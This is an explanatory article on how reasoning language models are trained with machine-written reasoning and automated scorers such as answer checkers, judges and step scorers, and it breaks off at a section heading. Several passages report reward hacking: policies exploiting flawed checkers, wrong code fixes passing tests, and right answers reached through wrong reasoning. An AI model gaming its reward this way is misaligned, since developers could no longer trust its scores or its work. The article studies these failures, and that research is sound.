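# Training reasoning models on machine-written reasoning and automated scores

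## How reasoning models are trained and where human scores came in

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its reasoning at length before answering. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was the first to show how much this could improve performance in mathematics and programming. Developers make reasoning models by training an existing language model further, which is called post-training. In the early 2020s, post-training relied on people to write example answers and rank the answers that models gave. Models now write much of the example reasoning, and programs or other models do much of the scoring. Researchers disagree about how far automated scores can replace human judgement, and about whether a model trained on another model's reasoning learns to work problems out or only to imitate how the reasoning looks.

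### From predicting text to solving problems

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next in a text. To write, it picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers first train it on trillions of tokens of existing text, adjusting the network to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. The trained model can continue text well, but Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* that continuing text is not the same as following instructions. If asked what twelve pens cost when three cost 2 dollars, a model with only this training may well reply with another textbook exercise instead of an answer.

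Suppose a model is asked what twelve pens cost if three cost 2 dollars. It can write "8 dollars" at once, or it can first write "Twelve pens are four lots of three. Each lot costs 2 dollars. 4 × 2 = 8." The text before the answer is a reasoning chain. It helps because each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next one, so once the model has written "four lots", only a small step remains. A reasoning model might go on to try a second method, pricing one pen at two thirds of a dollar and multiplying by twelve. Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) write in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* that an ordinary model's chain tends to pursue one approach without checking it, while a reasoning model explores several and can turn back. They call the chains "thoughts" but warn that the word implies no likeness to human thinking.

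Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to copy worked solutions. Given a question and its solution, training raises the probability of each token of the solution given the tokens before it. Suppose that after "Twelve pens are" the model gives the token "four" a probability of 0.2. The loss on that token, which training reduces, is −log 0.2, or about 1.6. When the probability reaches 0.8, the loss is about 0.2. The procedure weights every token equally and doesn't check for errors, so if the solution contained the line "4 × 2 = 6", the model would be trained to produce that line too.

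Reinforcement learning needs no worked solution. The model, called the "policy", writes its own attempts, and a scorer gives each one a number. Suppose it writes eight attempts at the pens problem and three of them end in 8. The scorer gives those three a 1 and the other five a 0. Many methods then subtract the group's average, here 0.375, which leaves each correct attempt with a weight of 0.625 and each wrong one with −0.375. Training makes the tokens in the correct attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely. Wang and colleagues show that supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning fit one update rule and differ in the coefficient on each token, which is always 1 in supervised fine-tuning and depends on the score in reinforcement learning. A single score for the whole attempt doesn't identify which steps were right, so if an attempt reaches 8 despite a wrong step,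 training reinforces that step too.

### How human scores entered

Human judgements entered this process through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Researchers had already tried it on simulated robots and Atari games, and then on summaries. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI applied it to many kinds of instructions. They started from GPT-3 and hired about 40 contractors.

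The contractors first wrote model answers, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on a set of about 13,000 prompts. Then came the rankings. For a prompt, a contractor saw between four and nine outputs and put them in order, which yields between 6 and 36 pairwise comparisons; this set covered 33,000 prompts. To these comparisons the team fitted a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Suppose a contractor prefers the "four lots" solution to the claim that twelve pens cost 24 dollars. The loss on that pair is

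loss = −log σ( r(better) − r(worse) )

where r is the reward model's number and σ turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. If the better answer gets 1.5 and the worse one −0.5, the difference of 2 corresponds to an 88% chance that a person would prefer the first. With the numbers swapped the chance is 12% and the loss about seventeen times as large.

Last came reinforcement learning, on 31,000 prompts that carried no human labels at all. The reward model supplied every score, and the policy trained to maximise

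r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, π is the probability that the current policy gives to that answer, π₀ is the probability that its fine-tuned starting point gives to it, and β is the weight of the second term. That term penalises the policy for drifting from its starting point. Ouyang and colleagues added it to limit over-optimisation, in which a policy finds answers that the reward model scores too highly.

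Contractors preferred the outputs of a version with 1.3 billion parameters trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. The reward model still only roughly matched human judgments. In a separate test, such models predicted the choices of contractors outside their training group 69.6% of the time, though the contractors themselves agreed with one another on only 72.6% of comparisons. Automated scoring was in a sense part of the method from the start, since people graded a sample of outputs and a model graded the rest.

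### Why developers wanted other scorers

The obvious reason to replace human labels with a model's is cost. In *Lecture 7* of a course on post-training, Lambert estimates that one human preference label costs between $1 and more than $10, while one from a model costs less than a cent. Models also return labels far sooner, which shortens experiments. Lambert adds that the switch became workable only with GPT-4-class models, because earlier ones were too unreliable to generate or grade training data.

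Human grading also costs more as problems get harder. Anyone can mark the pens problem, but a contract or a long proof needs a specialist. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that in October 2026 recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for attorneys to teach and grade models. Some work is too hard for even a specialist to judge reliably in a reasonable time. Paying people to write explanations is no cheaper, and Marjanović and colleagues recall that early attempts to teach reasoning this way were expensive because they needed large amounts of human annotation.

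凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a feature on people who train AI, describes a growing worry in the industry that chatbots trained on ratings had become good at sounding clever but were still not dependable enough to be useful. Programming was the exception, because a computer can run the code to test whether it works. Mathematics problems with a known answer can be checked too. In both fields, developers could score the result directly instead of imitating people's preferences.

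### One cycle, two feedback loops

Training now runs in a cycle. A model generates several attempts at each problem, a scorer scores them, an update shifts the model towards the high-scoring attempts, and the updated model generates the next batch.

This cycle contains two feedback loops. In the first, a model's outputs become training data for the next model. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek had an intermediate model write about 600,000 reasoning examples to train its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. In the second, a model's judgements become the scores used to train that model or its successor.

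A developer can recycle a model's text without recycling its judgements, or the reverse. Suppose a model writes solutions to the pens problem and a program keeps those that end in 8, the figure in a teacher's answer key. The text is recycled, but the judgement came from the teacher. If instead a model picks the best of several solutions that schoolteachers wrote, and the developer fine-tunes on its picks, only the judgements are recycled. The risks differ. Recycled text passes on a model's habits, including wrong steps that happened to reach a right answer, and it can become less varied over many rounds (the extreme case is model collapse). Recycled judgements pass on a model's blind spots. A model that treats a confident tone as a sign of correctness will reward confident answers, and having it grade more of them will not reveal the mistake.

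*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a system with both loops. DeepSeek first trained specialist models by reinforcement learning. Simple programs and test cases can score the tasks that are easy to verify. For the rest, the model being trained judges its own answers using written criteria and "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations", and it learns to judge and to answer at the same time. DeepSeek then distilled more than ten of these specialists into a single student model, which writes its own attempts and learns to match the specialists' token probabilities on them.

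### Errors in the score

A false accept is a wrong or empty output that the scorer marks as good. For example, a program that only looks for the character 8 would pass the wrong answer "twelve pens cost 18 dollars". One such error adds a little noise, but reinforcement learning makes high-scoring outputs more frequent, and the policy may end up listing every number from 1 to 100, which always includes an 8. Raising the score in this way, without improving what the developer wanted to measure, is called reward hacking. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) cites several studies in which judges, language models that return a verdict or score on an output, generalised better than conventional reward models and so reduced the risk of reward hacking, although judges can also make false accepts.

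How well a scorer can work depends on the generation–verification gap, which is how much easier it is to check a solution than to produce one. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 391 takes some searching, while checking 17 × 23 takes one multiplication. The pens problem has almost no gap, since the natural way to check the answer is to do the sum again. An answer key makes checking easy, but only because somebody has already done the sum. Essays and business plans have no answer key, and it is hard to say how much easier they are to check than to write, if at all.

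### The scorers, by distance from human judgement

| Scorer | What it does with the pens problem | What people still supply |
|---|---|---|
| Human grader | Reads the answer, and perhaps the working, then marks or ranks it | Every single score |
| Answer checker | Extracts the final number and compares it with 8 | The reference answer (or the tests, for code) and the rule for what counts as a match |
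| Judge | Reads the whole output and returns a verdict or score | The criteria or instructions, and often the human preferences on which the judge trained |
| The model itself | Marks its own attempts while it trains | Problems and criteria, and in DeepSeek-V4's case a small set of annotations |

Step scorers, models that rate the individual steps of a chain, can be at several of these distances, depending on who or what marked the steps they were trained on. Distance is also a poor guide to accuracy. For example, a well-made answer checker will grade the pens problem more accurately than a tired human.

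### Who supplies what now

Lambert writes that the current balance between human and synthetic data varies by stage. In supervised fine-tuning, synthetic data (anything a model generated in whole or in part) has largely replaced human-written data, because at scale it is better than what most human writers produce. For preference data, academic studies find that model labels perform about as well as human ones, yet the leading companies treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage. Benchmarks still need people to establish the right answers. Lambert also relays a rule of thumb that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while synthetic labels are consistent but pass systematic biases on to the models trained on them.

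NVIDIA trained the judge for Nemotron 3 Nano on two collections of human preferences and a synthetic safety set, rewarding it for predicting how people had ranked and rated the answers. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reuses the same collections for a judge built on a Qwen model, which compares every pair of answers that the policy gives to a prompt. With *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA also released the judge, so other developers can train against it without collecting their own labels. Anthropic discloses less. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists synthetic data from other models among the training material and says that crowd workers still help with preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing.

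In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) compared human and synthetic preference data at matched budgets by training three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters for helpfulness and for summarisation. A human example cost an estimated $1.30 and a synthetic one between one and two cents, so $1,000 bought 769 human examples or, for helpfulness, nearly 100,000 synthetic ones. Most of the improvement from synthetic data came within the first few hundred dollars, after which results levelled off. Human data never did better at equal cost. $13,000 of it did beat the best synthetic result on helpfulness for two of the three models, but on summarisation it did not do so for any of them. Mixing the two sources did not help.

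A language model decided which answers won. It agreed with two human annotators about as often as they agreed with each other, but both annotators were authors of the study and compared only 50 pairs per task. The synthetic price includes the cost of running the generator and the judge, but not the cost of the human data used to make them. Neither task requires a long reasoning chain, so the finding applies to preferences and doesn't show who should score reasoning.

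Companies that supply human-made training data are still in business despite cheap machine-made labels. Mercor, which recruits professionals to produce training data, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than a year earlier. About 91% of that came from companies that build foundation models, according to a financial document reported by The Information and cited in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026). Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to its contractors.

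Their work has changed, though. On one Mercor project that 凤凰网 describes, several hundred people wrote questions that a user might ask, ideal answers, and detailed lists of what made each answer ideal. Each task took several hours. People who write such lists don't score any outputs, but a judge can apply one list to thousands of them. 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) reports the same shift, saying that AI companies used to order labels and now order tasks, simulated environments and the verifiers that check the results. Some researchers expect simulated environments to replace human feedback in part of this work, and in July 2026 Mercor announced that it was buying Deeptune, a start-up that designs them.

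## Generating reasoning chains and keeping those with correct answers

The simplest replacement for human scoring of reasoning is to check the final answer. A developer collects problems with known answers, samples several chains for each from a model, and trains on the chains that end correctly. Researchers call this rejection sampling when the training is ordinary fine-tuning on those chains, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) when the check supplies the score for reinforcement learning. Nobody reads the reasoning in either case. Both methods assume, as Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) state in *STaR*, that chains leading to correct answers are better than chains leading to wrong ones. This assumption fails most often where a correct answer is easy to guess.

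### STaR

STaR, short for Self-Taught Reasoner, needs a set of questions with answers and about ten worked examples. Each round goes as follows:

1. Put the worked examples in front of every question and have the model write a chain and an answer.
2. Discard the chains whose answers are wrong.
3. For each question the model got wrong, show it the correct answer as a hint and have it write a chain that leads there. Keep the chains that reach the answer, and delete the hint from the training example.
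4. Fine-tune the original model on everything kept, then begin the next round with the result.

The training loop stalls if the model learns nothing from problems it can't solve. For these problems, Zelikman and colleagues give the model the correct answer as a hint and have it write a chain that justifies the answer, which they call rationalization. For example, one question asks where you put your grapes just before checking out. With "grocery cart" marked as correct, the model only has to explain why that answer makes sense. In their notation, the model normally samples a chain r from p(r | x), where x is the question, and with the hint it samples from p(r | x, y), where y is the answer. The training example leaves out the hint, so the model trains as if it had found the answer unaided, even though the chain may be a justification written backwards from the answer.

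The base model was GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters. On CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option questions about everyday life, STaR reached 72.5%. The same model fine-tuned to answer directly reached 60.0%, and a version of GPT-3 thirty times larger reached 73.0%. The hint accounted for 3.7 points of STaR's result. On adding numbers of up to five digits, STaR reached 89.5% after 16 rounds, compared with 76.3% for direct answers. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, it reached only 10.7%, and the hint barely helped. Two years later, *DeepSeekMath* (2024) reported 88.2% on GSM8K for a model of about the same size. STaR's scores are now outdated, but the method is still used as a baseline. *EpiCaR* (2026) uses it this way and notes that it often damages calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right.

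Zelikman and colleagues also had 20 crowd workers rank chains for questions the model had answered correctly. The workers were 74% more likely to prefer STaR's chains to explanations people had written for an earlier dataset. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of getting good explanations from people and don't take it as a sign of human-level explanation.

All the failures they list are chains with correct answers. Some are circular, stating that the answer must have a certain property, that this option has it, and that this option is therefore the answer. The team also tried sampling more chains at a higher temperature, which makes the model's choice of tokens more random. This produced more chains that reached correct answers through incorrect reasoning, and on addition problems the written working became nonsense. They warn that yes/no questions yield many poor chains and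 call filtering out bad reasoning an open problem.

### Reinforcement learning with an answer checker

STaR is close to reinforcement learning. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the update for each attempt is the score times the gradient of the attempt's log-probability, so wrong attempts contribute nothing. Reinforcement learning goes further by making wrong attempts less likely. It also samples attempts from the current model, and *DeepSeekMath* tested that difference separately. The team fine-tuned one model on correct solutions sampled from its starting version and another on correct solutions sampled afresh as it trained. The two performed similarly early on, but the model trained on fresh samples later did clearly better.

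The answer checker can be quite simple. In *ReSI-Math* (2026), the model puts its final answer in a box, and the checker handles ordinary numbers, multiple-choice letters, fractions, radicals, coordinates and symbolic expressions.

Many developers turn these scores into updates with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced. For a group of G attempts at one question with scores r₁ to r_G, the advantage of attempt i is

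Aᵢ = ( rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G) ) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation. In the earlier example, with three of eight attempts at the pens problem correct, subtracting the mean left weights of 0.625 and −0.375. GRPO also divides them by the standard deviation, √(0.375 × 0.625), or about 0.484. (This is the population version, which *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) specifies.) Each correct attempt therefore gets 1.29 and each wrong one −0.77. Every token in an attempt carries that attempt's advantage. Other groups of eight come out like this:

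| Correct attempts out of 8 | Advantage of a correct attempt | Advantage of a wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to score | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 3 | 1.29 | −0.77 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none to score |

Training strongly reinforces a rare success, while a group of attempts that all score the same gives no training signal. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes two common modifications. DAPO filters out groups with identical scores. Dr. GRPO drops the division by the standard deviation. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), that division favours questions whose attempts are nearly all right or nearly all wrong.

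The quantity that GRPO maximises, averaged over attempts, is

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A ) − β KL

Here ρ is the probability of the attempt under the updated policy divided by its probability when the model sampled it. *DeepSeekMath* computes this ratio token by token. The clip limits how far one batch can move the model. With ε at 0.2, raising a correct attempt's probability by more than 20% doesn't increase the objective further. The KL term penalises drift from a reference model, much like the penalty in reinforcement learning from human feedback.

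An older method, PPO, trains a second network of about the policy's size to predict the eventual score from a partial answer. This network takes up memory, and the eventual score of a reasoning chain is hard to predict because the model may later retract what it has written. GRPO replaces the prediction with the group's average score.

### DeepSeek-R1 without human-written chains

*DeepSeekMath* still used scores from a learned reward model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the same company's work on scoring reasoning by rules alone. To train the first resulting model, R1-Zero, DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model trained only to predict text, and skipped supervised fine-tuning. DeepSeek rewarded the model for correct answers and, with equal weight, for putting its reasoning between the required markers. Each training step used 32 questions with 16 attempts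 at each.

Over 10,400 steps, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised it to 86.7%. The chains grew much longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" appeared five to seven times as often.

*DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that R1-Zero's base model had already been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, as well as web pages containing many answers written by OpenAI's models. To test whether earlier exposure to reasoning models explained the gains, DeepSeek repeated the experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out before o1. After about 10,000 updates, it scored 22.3% on the same competition, against 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version. The model therefore improved without exposure to o1-style chains, although it scored far below R1-Zero.

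### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero's chains were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, so DeepSeek built R1 in further stages, starting with a few thousand "cold-start" examples. To make these, R1-Zero wrote several chains for each prompt, and programs kept those with correct answers and a readable format. Human annotators rewrote some of the chains in a natural, conversational style. A language model then rewrote more chains in the same style, and people checked the results.

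DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on these examples and then ran reinforcement learning with answer checkers. It added a reward for the proportion of words in the right language, which made the chains more readable but slightly reduced performance.

DeepSeek then used rejection sampling. The resulting model wrote several responses to each prompt, and DeepSeek kept only correct ones, discarding chains with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. Where rules couldn't check an answer, DeepSeek-V3 compared it with a reference answer. This produced the roughly 600,000 reasoning examples mentioned earlier. About 200,000 more examples covered writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks, and came partly from DeepSeek-V3's training data. DeepSeek went back to the base model and fine-tuned it on all 800,000 or so examples. A second round of reinforcement learning then combined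 answer checking with reward models for helpfulness and safety.

| Model | Latest training stage | AIME 2024 | IF-Eval (following instructions) | AlpacaEval 2.0 (open-ended requests) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning on the base model | 77.9% | 46.6% | 24.7% |
| Dev1 | Fine-tuning the base model on cold-start examples | 59.0% | 71.7% | 50.1% |
| Dev2 | Reinforcement learning with answer checkers | 74.0% | 72.0% | 55.8% |
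| Dev3 | Fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 examples | 78.1% | 78.1% | 62.1% |
| R1 | Reinforcement learning with checkers and reward models | 79.8% | 83.3% | 87.6% |

The cold start made the model much better at following instructions but lowered its AIME score by 19 points, a drop that *DeepSeek-R1* attributes to the small size of the cold-start set. Dev3 provides the best evidence for rejection sampling. It had no reinforcement learning, yet it slightly outscored Dev2, the model that had generated its reasoning examples, on AIME. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so the four-point lead may mean little, but fine-tuning on filtered chains evidently preserved the gains from reinforcement learning. The finished R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and outperformed 96.3% of human competitors on Codeforces, a competitive programming site.

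DeepSeek reports that creating the fine-tuning data took 5,000 GPU hours, or $10,000 at an assumed rental price. That is a little over a cent per example, not counting the cost of the annotators.

### Where people remained, and why DeepSeek avoided learned rewards

People didn't score R1's attempts at mathematics or code, but annotators set the style of the chains, checked the cold-start data, and verified outputs for the non-reasoning examples, where DeepSeek had no reliable automatic signal. People had also already worked out the answers to the exam and competition questions. For programming problems without public tests, an earlier DeepSeek model wrote candidate tests. The company dropped those that gave wrong results on existing correct submissions and favoured those that exposed faulty ones. It also partly automated the preference judgments by training the helpfulness reward model on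 66,000 comparisons made by DeepSeek-V3.

*DeepSeek-R1* gives two reasons for not using learned reward models on reasoning tasks. They are vulnerable to reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning, and retraining them to keep up takes computing power and complicates the pipeline. DeepSeek saw this hacking with its helpfulness reward model, when the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces fell. It therefore used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. It also abandoned models that score individual reasoning steps, partly because of reward hacking.

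### How many correct answers are guesses?

An answer checker can't tell a solution from a lucky guess. Suppose a model truly solves 30% of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest. It gets 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.175 of them right by luck, so 0.475 of its chains pass. Of the chains kept, 0.175 / 0.475, or 37%, are lucky guesses. If a guess succeeds only 2% of the time, luck contributes 0.014 out of 0.314, about 4%. In general, with s the share truly solved and g the chance that a guess passes,

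share of lucky guesses = (1 − s)g / ( s + (1 − s)g )

| Chance that a guess passes | Model solves 30% | Model solves 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (two options) | 54% | 90% |
| 25% (four options) | 37% | 83% |
| 10% (ten options) | 19% | 66% |
| 2% (open-ended answer) | 4% | 28% |

The table shows that harder questions, often proposed as a remedy, make the problem worse if the format stays the same. They help only when the answer also becomes harder to guess.

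The problem affects real training sets. Of the roughly 80,000 reasoning prompts used in R1's reinforcement learning, 22,000 were multiple-choice science questions with four to eight options. *ContextRL* (2026) gives an example from a physics question about magnets, where a model chose the right option after saying that two facing south poles attract each other. A checker that looks only at the final answer would have given that chain full reward.

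The damage from lucky guesses depends on the training method. Rejection sampling trains on lucky guesses at full weight and discards unlucky ones, while reinforcement learning also penalises the unlucky ones. If the model solves a four-option question in 30% of its attempts and guesses in the rest, its average score is 0.475. Sound attempts score 1 and guesses average 0.25, so over many attempts training favours solving. On a question the model never solves, guesses are compared only with other guesses, so training does not discourage guessing itself. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that this is why reasoning models sometimes search for an answer that fits instead of deriving one, since under an answer-only reward a guess followed by a check always beats giving up. The paper does not include the training experiment that would confirm this.

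Rewarding only the final answer can also lead a model to stop writing out its reasoning. *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on two tasks. When the task was to find the longest increasing subsequence in a list, the model dropped its reasoning chain after a few updates and wrote only terse answers. Training on a scheduling task improved both the answers and the accuracy of the selection behind them.

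### Making guesses fail

The usual remedy is to remove the answer options from multiple-choice questions. For *Big-Math*, Albalak, Phung and colleagues (2025) assembled about 250,000 mathematics problems for reinforcement learning. Their filters flagged 117,018 multiple-choice questions and thousands of true/false and yes/no questions in the source collections. They rewrote 47,010 of the multiple-choice questions as open-ended ones. *FEVO* (2025) does the same for finance questions.

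Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, object that this throws away something useful, namely wrong options that experts designed to catch specific misunderstandings. They also point out that models don't guess evenly, because some options are easy to rule out. In their formula, the chance that flawed reasoning still picks the right one of n options is

(1 − λ)s + λ/n

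where λ is the weight of pure guessing and s, in this formula, is the model's leaning towards the correct option for other reasons, such as the weakness of the alternatives.

To test this, Guo and colleagues trained models on questions cut down to two options. Qwen2-7B scored 39.9% on a ten-option test after training with the least tempting wrong option, 46.7% with a randomly chosen one, and 47.0% with the most tempting one. A blind guess had a 50% chance of being correct in all three training sets, so the quality of the wrong option clearly matters. Most of the benefit came from avoiding very weak options, since the most tempting option did little better than a random one. They conclude that the number of options matters less than researchers had thought. Their results for Llama-3.1-8B support this less. It scored 58.6% after training on ten options and at most 53.2% after training on two,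 though part of the gap may arise because the ten-option training questions matched the format of the test.

Some researchers do the opposite to train on tasks that have no checkable answer. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025) gives the model two responses to a request and asks which is better, so a checker can mark the choice. A random guess is then correct half the time, which puts the method in the worst row of the table.

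For code, using more tests makes a wrong program less likely to pass. If a wrong program has a 25% chance of passing any one test, and the tests are independent, it has a 1.6% chance of passing three. Real tests tend to miss the same errors, so adding tests helps less than this. Gupta and Joshi report that measured success rates on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, fell by up to 29% when its tests were expanded 80-fold. On 28.5% of tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, which uses real software bugs, an attacker allowed repeated tries found an incorrect fix that passed the tests.

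Failing a stricter test doesn't prove that a program is wrong, either. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) audited 2,821 rewarded programs that a fuller set of tests rejected. About 48% were wrong, with an uncertainty range of 36% to 61%. The rest included adequate programs that failed because a test was defective or they ran out of time. According to Gupta and Joshi, the leaky tests inflated the training reward by about 8 points, while accuracy on unseen problems hardly changed.

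### When the checker is wrong

Rule-based checkers for mathematics rarely accept a wrong answer, but they more often reject a right one, for instance because the model wrote 0.5 where the answer key has 1/2. Gupta and Joshi report that at least 99% of the answers these checkers accept are correct, but that the checkers recognise only 86 to 93% of correct answers. One audit of 226,000 rejected responses found that 38.5% were correct.

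Random errors of this kind are surprisingly cheap. If a checker accepts wrong answers at rate a and rejects right ones at rate b, the average difference in score between right and wrong attempts shrinks from 1 to

J = 1 − a − b

As long as J is above zero, training still tends to improve the model, but more slowly. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with the rewards flipped on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped, so a J above zero does not guarantee improvement.

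Checker errors are far more dangerous when the policy can learn to trigger them. Egashira and colleagues altered a checker for arithmetic problems to accept any response containing the word "python". Accuracy after training was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a sound checker. A checker's average error rate is a poor predictor of such effects. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) compared a checker that accepted near misses both above and below the correct number with one that accepted them on only one side. The one-sided checker accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but training with it gave worse results, apparently because it steadily pushed the model towards overestimates or underestimates.

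### A model's own chains or a teacher's

A developer can filter chains written by the model itself or by a stronger teacher. Training on a model's own chains doesn't require a stronger model, but it can only reinforce solutions the model sometimes finds. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, 16 attempts have only about a 15% chance of including a correct one, and without a correct one there is nothing to train on. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that in DeepSeek's early trials with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters, the chains also grew longer and more repetitive without becoming more accurate on AIME.

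The same paper compares the two sources on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. After more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on its own attempts, the model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024. Fine-tuning the original model instead on the 800,000 examples made with R1, without reinforcement learning, produced a score of 72.6%. The distilled model also scored higher on code, with 57.2% compared to 40.2%.

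This makes the teacher's chains the obvious choice for a developer with a strong teacher and a small model to train. However, the comparison leaves out the cost of training the teacher, and someone has to train the first strong model without a teacher. DeepSeek concludes that further progress may still require larger base models and more reinforcement learning.

Some methods combine the two. STaR gives the model a hint on problems it can't solve, but the model still writes the chain. *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation* (2026) provides more help by giving the teacher model human experts' solutions to read. From 903 past AIME problems, it keeps the 417 that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model failed to solve in 32 attempts. The distillation step in DeepSeek-V4, described earlier, also combines the two.

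### Why the method stays close to mathematics and code

Answer checking needs a short result that is known in advance and that a program can recognise. Albalak and colleagues required every problem in their collection to have a single correct answer that is a number or formula. A proof has no final answer to compare, so a person or program has to assess its steps. Their filters flagged 40,509 proof questions for removal, and DeepSeek left proofs out of R1's training because it is difficult to determine whether they are correct.

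Even in subjects with definite answers, correctness can be hard to check automatically. Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based checkers recognise only 35 to 58% of correct answers to general science questions. DeepSeek found that using a language model to compare answers with a reference works well for answers of a phrase or a sentence but poorly for long ones. R1's fine-tuning data reflects this difficulty, with about 606,000 reasoning examples from mathematics and code and only about 20,500 from science and logic.

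*DeepSeek-R1* treats finding a reliable reward for writing tasks as an unsolved problem. When a task has no reference answer, a developer must either find a scorer that can assess the output or derive the reward from the model being trained.

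## Scoring steps and proofs without human graders

An answer checker accepts lucky guesses and can't grade proofs. Solving both problems requires scoring the reasoning itself. People can do this, but slowly, so developers have tried to replace them with labels based on how often a step leads to the right answer, with language models trained to find flaws in proofs, and with programs that check proofs written in a formal language.

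### PRM800K, the human baseline

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), by Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI, set the human baseline for scoring steps. Annotators read model-written solutions to competition problems from the MATH dataset and marked individual steps as good, neutral or bad. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 marks on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The team used it to train a step scorer that estimates the probability that each step is correct.

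Multiplying these probabilities gives a score for the whole solution. Four steps rated 0.99, 0.95, 0.3 and 0.9 give 0.25, so one doubtful step is enough to make the score low. Multiplication also lowers the scores of long solutions, since thirty steps rated 0.98 each give only 0.55. Some later work uses the lowest step score instead.

When choosing solutions for annotators to label, the team favoured "convincing" ones, which the current scorer rated highly despite a wrong final answer. Each label was more useful this way because such a solution almost certainly contains a bad step that the scorer missed.

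In the main test, a model wrote up to 1,860 solutions to each problem and the step scorer picked one. Its picks were correct on 78.2% of problems, compared with 72.4% for a scorer trained only on final answers and 69.6% for a majority vote. The team did not use the step scorer as a reward for reinforcement learning.

### Labels from continuations

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the annotators with an answer key and a second model. They define a good step as one from which a model can still reach the correct answer. To label a step, they cut the solution off after it, have the second model write N continuations, and count how many end correctly. If c of them do, the step gets one of two labels:

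soft label = c / N

hard label = 1 if c is at least 1, otherwise 0

If six of eight continuations from the step "Twelve pens are four lots of three" in the pens problem end in 8 dollars, the step's soft label is 0.75 and its hard label is 1. The two failures lower the soft label even though they may come from later arithmetic mistakes.

Now suppose the model writes the wrong step "Twelve pens are three lots of three". A capable model may correct this in the next line and reach 8 dollars. If six of eight continuations recover, the wrong step gets the same labels as the right one. The opposite error happens on hard problems, where a sound step gets a 0 because the model can't finish the solution from there.

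Extra continuations make the hard label more lenient. If a model recovers from a certain wrong step 10% of the time, the chance that at least one of N continuations succeeds is 1 − 0.9ᴺ, which is 34% for four continuations, 57% for eight and 81% for sixteen. *Math-Shepherd* reports this effect in a comparison with 160 steps labelled by hand. Hard labels matched the manual labels 86% of the time with four continuations, and less often with more. Soft labels kept improving as continuations were added, but scorers trained on the two kinds of label performed about equally well, so *Math-Shepherd* used hard labels for convenience.

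They labelled about 440,000 solutions this way, with eight continuations per step. Reinforcement learning with a reward after every step then raised a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. Training the same model with a learned scorer that rated only the whole solution gave 81.8% on GSM8K and 31.3% on MATH.

The step scorer chose solutions better than a majority vote did before it was used to train the model with reinforcement learning, but worse afterwards. With 256 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems, the scorer's accuracy was 37.3% before training, against 35.1% for the vote. After training, it was 41.1%, against 42.3%. *Math-Shepherd* suggests that the scorer was no longer good enough to supervise the stronger model.

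### Future success is not correctness

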